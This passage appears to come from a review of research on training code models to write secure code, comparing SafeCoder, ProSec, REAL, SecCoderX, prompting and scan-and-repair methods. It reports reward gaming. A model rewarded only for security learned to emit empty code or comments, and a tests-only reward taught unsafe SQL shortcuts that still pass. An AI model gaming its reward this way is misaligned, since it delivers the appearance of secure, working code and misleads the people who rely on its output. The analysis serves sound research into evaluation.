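With this prefix, the share of secure programs from CodeGen, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 59% to 92%. Its score on the HumanEval programming problems barely changed. A prefix trained for the opposite purpose lowered the share to 37%. Since the model itself stayed the same, it must already have had most of what it needed to write either secure or insecure code. That supports the view that models can write more secure code than they usually do, at least for the common weaknesses in this test.

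A successor, SafeCoder, builds the lesson into instruction tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to follow requests. In He, Vero and colleagues (2024), *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, each training example consists of a request, a secure program and an insecure program that does the same job. The method compares the two programs and marks the tokens that differ. Training then reduces this loss, counting only the marked tokens:

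loss = − Σ log P(secure token) − Σ log(1 − P(insecure token))

The left-hand sum shrinks as the model gives the secure tokens more probability, and the right-hand sum shrinks as it gives the insecure tokens less. Suppose that after `api_key=` the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a quotation mark, which begins a hard-coded key, and 0.3 to `os`, which begins the repaired version. The left-hand sum then pushes the model's score for `os` up in proportion to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the right-hand sum pushes the score for the quotation mark down in proportion to 0.6. These pushes weaken as the repaired version becomes more likely, falling to 0.1 and 0.05 once the probabilities are 0.9 for `os` and 0.05 for the quotation mark.

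On its own, this loss might also teach the model to avoid quotation marks where the code needs an ordinary string. SafeCoder mixes in five or twelve times as many ordinary tasks, depending on the experiment, and trains on them in the usual way.

Jingxuan He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on six models and 60 scenarios. The share of secure programs rose from about 60% to about 90%, with little change on HumanEval or on tests of general knowledge. One of their training pairs lengthens an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits, which corrects a mistake that the Codex researchers had counted in 2021.

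Two features of the test make the method look better. The researchers used CodeQL both to confirm the repairs in the training data and to grade the output. Improta and colleagues' cleaning experiment had the same weakness with Semgrep. The test also measured security and correctness on different tasks, so a model could keep its score on HumanEval, which tests small self-contained functions, and still write database connections that are secure only because they don't work.

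### Preferring the model's own repair

Real fixes for insecure code are scarce. Xu, Su and colleagues (2024) report in *ProSec* that SafeCoder's search of 145 million commits yielded 465 usable entries. They suggest that programmers avoid most insecure code before committing, so the mistakes and their fixes never become public. Ordinary training requests don't help much either, since only about 0.7% of those in a standard set led a model to write a detectable flaw.

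ProSec manufactures the missing examples. For a hard-coded key, the procedure would run like this:

1. A general model (Claude 3.5 Haiku in the experiments) rewrites an ordinary request so that it invites the weakness. It might turn a request to add up an order into a request to charge the customer through a payment service.
2. The model in training answers several times, and a static analyser picks out the answers that contain the flaw.
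3. The same model receives a flawed answer along with a description of the problem, and repairs it. The analyser keeps the repairs that pass.
4. Training makes the repair more likely, and the flawed answer less likely, as a response to the rewritten request.

The last step matters because the rewritten request omits the problem description the model had in step 3. Models often make mistakes in a first draft that they recognise on review, and ProSec is meant to teach them to avoid those mistakes in the draft.

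For each pair, the method reduces

loss = − log σ(*β* × [*L*(repair) − *L*(flawed)] − *γ*)

Here *L* is the average log-probability per token, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* and *γ* are constants. The loss is large while *L* is higher for the hard-coded key than for the repair. It becomes small only when *L* for the repair is higher by more than *γ*/*β*. Most repairs are longer than the shortcut, and averaging over tokens keeps the extra length alone from lowering their score.

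If training stopped there, the model might learn to read every string from the environment, including the name of a currency. ProSec therefore adds companion pairs in which the ordinary answer to an ordinary request is preferred to the repaired code.

An experiment that varied the number of companion pairs shows how easily a model can buy security by losing its ability to program:

| Training | Answers with a flaw | Programming problems solved |
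|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 43% |
| With a tenth of the companion pairs | 6% | 15% |
| With three-tenths | 28% | 42% |
| With seven-tenths | 26% | 45% |

Judged on security alone, the best model in the table is the one that can hardly program.

In the main test, ProSec cut CodeLlama-7B's rate of flawed answers from 52% to 26% on prompts from PurpleLlama, a benchmark of requests that invite flaws. For Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, the rate fell from 51% to 33%. The same kind of preference training on SafeCoder's real repairs lowered the rates only to 40% and 45%, respectively. Both models also did slightly better on general programming problems after ProSec. But Xu and colleagues again measured correctness on different tasks from those used to test security. The analyser they used in training also comes from earlier work with the same benchmark, so the models were trained to satisfy a checker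 close to the one that graded them.

### Rewarding code that works and is secure

SafeCoder and ProSec train on a fixed collection of answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above expectation more likely. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, combine two scores in a method called REAL:

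reward = *α* × security + (1 − *α*) × function

The security score is 1 if a program-analysis tool finds no flaw and 0 if it finds any. The function score is the share of unit tests the program passes. A program that crashes or won't run gets −1 instead. The weight *α* sets how much security counts.

Suppose the tool has a rule against hard-coded keys. Four possible answers to a request for a payment function would then earn these rewards:

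| Answer | Tests only (*α* = 0) | Security only (*α* = 1) | Equal weight (*α* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works, with the key in the source | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Works, and reads the key from the environment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contains only a comment | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reads the key from the environment, but the tests never set it, so the program crashes | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Rewarding only passed tests gives the model no credit for moving the key, while rewarding only security lets a comment score as high as a finished program. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues found that a model trained only on the security score learned to produce empty code or comments. When tests and security have equal weight, the second answer earns the highest reward. If a model's four attempts earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, the average is about 0.63, so training makes the last attempt more likely and the others a little less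 likely.

In the last row, the careful program scores worst of all unless the tests supply a value for the environment variable. Without that value, training meant to remove hard-coded credentials will teach the model to write them.

Yao and colleagues compared the rewards on Qwen2.5-Coder models, using two sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 weaknesses, and SafeSQL covers SQL injection. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters, where "both" means that one program passed every test and had no detected flaw:

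| Reward in training | SecCodePLT+: works | SecCodePLT+: no flaw found | SecCodePLT+: both | SafeSQL: works | SafeSQL: no flaw found | SafeSQL: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 30% | 39% | 11% | 65% | 88% | 59% |
| Tests only | 78% | 35% | 29% | 87% | 6% | 4% |
| Security only | 34% | 84% | 29% | 64% | 100% | 64% |
| Tests and security | 76% | 83% | 62% | 86% | 100% | 86% |

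The SafeSQL experiment that rewarded models only for passing tests offers some of the most direct evidence on where shortcuts come from. The model wrote safe queries in 88% of tasks before this training and 6% after it. The two smaller models fell from 54% to 5% and from 46% to 8%. Pasting the user's text into the query passes an ordinary test, and the reward did not penalize it. Because the pretraining data did not change, these results give some experimental support to the suspicion that post-training encourages shortcuts by rewarding code that runs. The effect depends on the tasks, however. On SecCodePLT+, the same reward lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's security rate only from 39% to 35%.

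Imitation worked less well than the combined reward. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model on correct, secure solutions from the same task sets gave joint rates of 46% and 73%, compared with 62% and 86% for REAL.

The same tool supplied the reward and graded the test, so the perfect score on SafeSQL means that the model had learned to write code that the tool accepts. Yao and colleagues designed the tool to flag code even when the danger is uncertain, so it is more likely to fail harmless code than to pass dangerous code, but it still relies on rules of thumb. The test tasks also closely resembled the training tasks. The problem with the tool does not affect the correctness gains, which were measured with ordinary unit tests.

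A security reward has no effect if the tasks never lead the model to write insecure code. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a reward that weights tests at 0.6 and the security scanner Bandit at 0.4. In its pilot, Bandit flagged nothing in any model's programs, so every program received the full 0.4.

### Rewarding resemblance to the original program

Writing tests for thousands of training tasks is expensive. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, replace them with a comparison. Their method, SecCoderX, checks whether each new answer still resembles what the model wrote before the training. A second model, trained on known vulnerabilities, judges whether the answer is secure. The reward is

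*format* + *security* + *length* + *security* × *length* × (1 + *similarity*)

*Format* is 1 for a properly marked code block. *Security* is 2 for a secure answer and 0 otherwise. *Length* is 1 if the answer is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, and drops to −2 if the answer is less than half as long. *Similarity* scores the structural similarity of the two programs from 0 to 1.

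If the original program had a hard-coded key, writing it again earns a reward of 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2. A repaired version with a similarity of 0.9 earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 × 1 × 1.9 = 7.8. An empty block of code counts as secure but earns 1 + 2 − 2 + 2 × (−2) × 1 = −3. The product at the end accounts for most of the difference between these rewards, because it adds 3.8 for the secure program of the right length and subtracts 4 for the empty block.

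Similarity is only a proxy for correctness, since a program can look similar and no longer work, and it may not be a very useful proxy. When the researchers removed the similarity term, fewer programs worked but slightly more were secure, and the joint score rose by half a point. The judge also makes mistakes. Across four sets of known vulnerabilities, it detected 81% of the flawed programs, and 59% of the programs it flagged were flawed.

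### Measuring both on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues also retested SafeCoder and ProSec with a joint score. A secure program counts in full if it works and in part if it partly works, while an insecure program counts for nothing. These are the averages over two benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B:

| Training | Secure | Function score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 57% | 32% |
| SafeCoder | 44% | 40% | 20% |
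| ProSec | 48% | 37% | 21% |
| SecCoderX | 54% | 56% | 36% |

By this measure, the two earlier methods made the model considerably less useful. Xu and colleagues found no loss from ProSec, but the results for CodeLlama-7B suggest how both findings could be right. CodeLlama solved 26% of problems in an extended version of HumanEval on the first attempt both before and after ProSec, while its function score on the security prompts fell from 36% to 14%. A general programming test can miss damage confined to the kind of code the training targeted.

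The retest by Wu and colleagues deserves some suspicion because they are rivals and had to reproduce ProSec's training on Qwen themselves. Yao and colleagues had also compared SafeCoder with untrained Qwen models, with different results. SafeCoder raised the joint rate in five of their six comparisons but lowered it from 59% to 44% for the largest model on SafeSQL. Whether SafeCoder does more harm than good therefore depends on the benchmark, though both teams found losses of function in some tests that the original evaluation would not have detected.

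SecCoderX's own gain is small. The reported improvement of about 10% is relative, and for this model it amounts to 3.4 points. Most of it comes from the benchmark on which another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the code worked, where the joint score rose from 32.0% to 37.3%. On the benchmark with unit tests, the score rose from 32.9% to 34.3%, and CodeLlama's fell by about a point. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models already had secure coding knowledge and needed only a suitable reward to bring it out. SVEN is better evidence for that because it kept the model's parameters frozen, while reinforcement learning changes them and can teach the model new knowledge as well as bring out what it already has.

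### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

Developers don't need to train a model if a better prompt gets the same result. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* compares fine-tuning with prompting on ten partly written programs in each of four languages. The prompting methods were an insecure example with a warning not to copy it, a checklist of security steps, and *meta prompting*, in which the model first writes its own instructions for secure coding. The fine-tuned models received the plain prompt.

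The table gives the reduction in total severity, which adds up a score of up to 10 for every weakness found:

| Model | Insecure example | Checklist | Meta prompting | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 50% | 69% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22% | 40% | 59% | 81% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 43% | 56% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 14% | 40% | 53% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 50% | 65% | Not available |

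Fine-tuning worked best for every model that allowed it, although meta prompting did slightly better for GPT-4.1's Python code (88% against 83%). The gains look smaller when measured by the number of affected programs, which fell by 63% to 68% with fine-tuning and by 40% to 54% with meta prompting. In some programs, a milder weakness had evidently replaced a serious one. A typical case was an added input check whose search pattern an attacker could make extremely slow. Fine-tuning introduced new weaknesses less often than the prompts did.

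The insecure-example and checklist prompts each eliminated SQL injection from most models' code, but neither reduced hard-coded credentials by more than half on average. Tony and colleagues' prompts had produced the same pattern with GPT-4 in 2023. The credential counts include placeholders such as `your_username`, so some of the remaining credentials were probably harmless.

The comparison favors fine-tuning over prompting because the researchers wrote the fine-tuning examples by hand as secure completions of the test programs themselves. The experiment shows that training can make a model write secure code for programs it has already seen, but leaves open how far this extends to unfamiliar ones. The researchers also checked the output for weaknesses with CodeQL, extra search scripts and manual review, but did not test whether the programs worked. Given the retests of SafeCoder and ProSec,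 the 80% fall in severity is hard to interpret without a correctness figure.

None of these experiments trained a leading model of late 2026, so they can't show whether similar training explains why Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol scored higher in Veracode's test.

### Reworded prompts and stricter grading

A trained habit is of little use if it disappears when the user phrases a request differently. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec. PromSec, which is unrelated to ProSec, does not change the model. It repeatedly scans the code, repairs it and rewrites the prompt to match. The tests changed the wording around each task in ways such as recasting comments as a beginner's question, reversing security advice, or removing most of the comments.

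Under the original style of grading, the defences mostly still worked. SVEN's secure rate on a CodeGen model fell from 94% to about 81% when the comments advised against security, and by about 9 points with a beginner's question. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89% to 81% with the reversed advice and to 86% with the beginner's question. Some of the loss from reversed advice may come from the model following instructions, because a comment that says to skip a check is also a request.

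The picture changed when the researchers ran tests that covered both function and security:

| Defence | CodeQL finds no flaw, original prompts | Passes the tests, original prompts | Passes the tests, beginner's question | Passes the tests, reversed advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3% | 5.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| SafeCoder | 64.8% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 13.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

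Most of the collapse had happened before anyone reworded a prompt. CodeQL passed nearly all of PromSec's programs, yet 60% of them did not work. One task was to write a function that creates an RSA key. PromSec's program created a sound 2,048-bit key but failed the tests because it never defined the function they needed to call.

Tessa and colleagues say the defences sacrifice function for security, but the table can't show that because it has no row for the same models without a defence. The models were already weak at programming. Even the largest CodeGen model in the study solved only 19% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt without SVEN, and 17% with it. A model like that would rarely produce a working, secure program on a harder test, however it was trained. Missing programs also count as failures, and SafeCoder gave no output for more than half of the tasks when prompted with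 a beginner's question.

The paper's better-known figures, of 3% to 18% secure and working code, come from a combined measure that is supposed to require each program to pass CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o's review and the tests. On the original prompts, the combined figures are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. Each is higher than the share that passed the tests alone, which is impossible under that rule. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the figures almost exactly match the share that GPT-4o approved, so the calculation probably left the tests out. The test results in the table are safer to use. They still support the call to grade security and function together, and they suggest that rewording the prompts makes the results even worse, though at rates this low a few programs make a large relative difference.

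### Filters and scanners after generation

The alternative to retraining is to check the code after the model has written it. In February 2023, GitHub Copilot added a filter that blocks insecure coding patterns, as He and Vechev note. Blocking suits a flaw like `verify=False`, because deleting that setting restores the safe default. But if the filter blocks a hard-coded key, the code still needs to get a key from somewhere else. In Leon's test of Copilot's chat window, the filter detected the hard-coded credentials but left them in place.

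A scanner can instead send the code back to the model for repair. Xu and colleagues compared this with ProSec, using Phi-3-mini:

| Method | Answers with a flaw |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 41% |
| Scan and repair, up to 3 attempts | 31% |
| Scan and repair, up to 5 attempts | 26% |
| Scan and repair, up to 10 attempts | 19% |
| ProSec, no scanning | 25% |

Five rounds of repair roughly matched the trained model, and ten rounds beat it. Xu and colleagues object that repair is too slow for suggestions that appear as a programmer types, because every request needs a scan and perhaps several more calls to the model. The delay matters less for a coding agent that already spends minutes running tests. A scanner is also easier to update than a trained model, since a new rule takes effect at once, while retraining requires new examples. But a scan-and-repair loop can fix only what its scanner detects,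 and CodeQL missed about two-thirds of the flawed samples in Firouzi and Ghafari's study.
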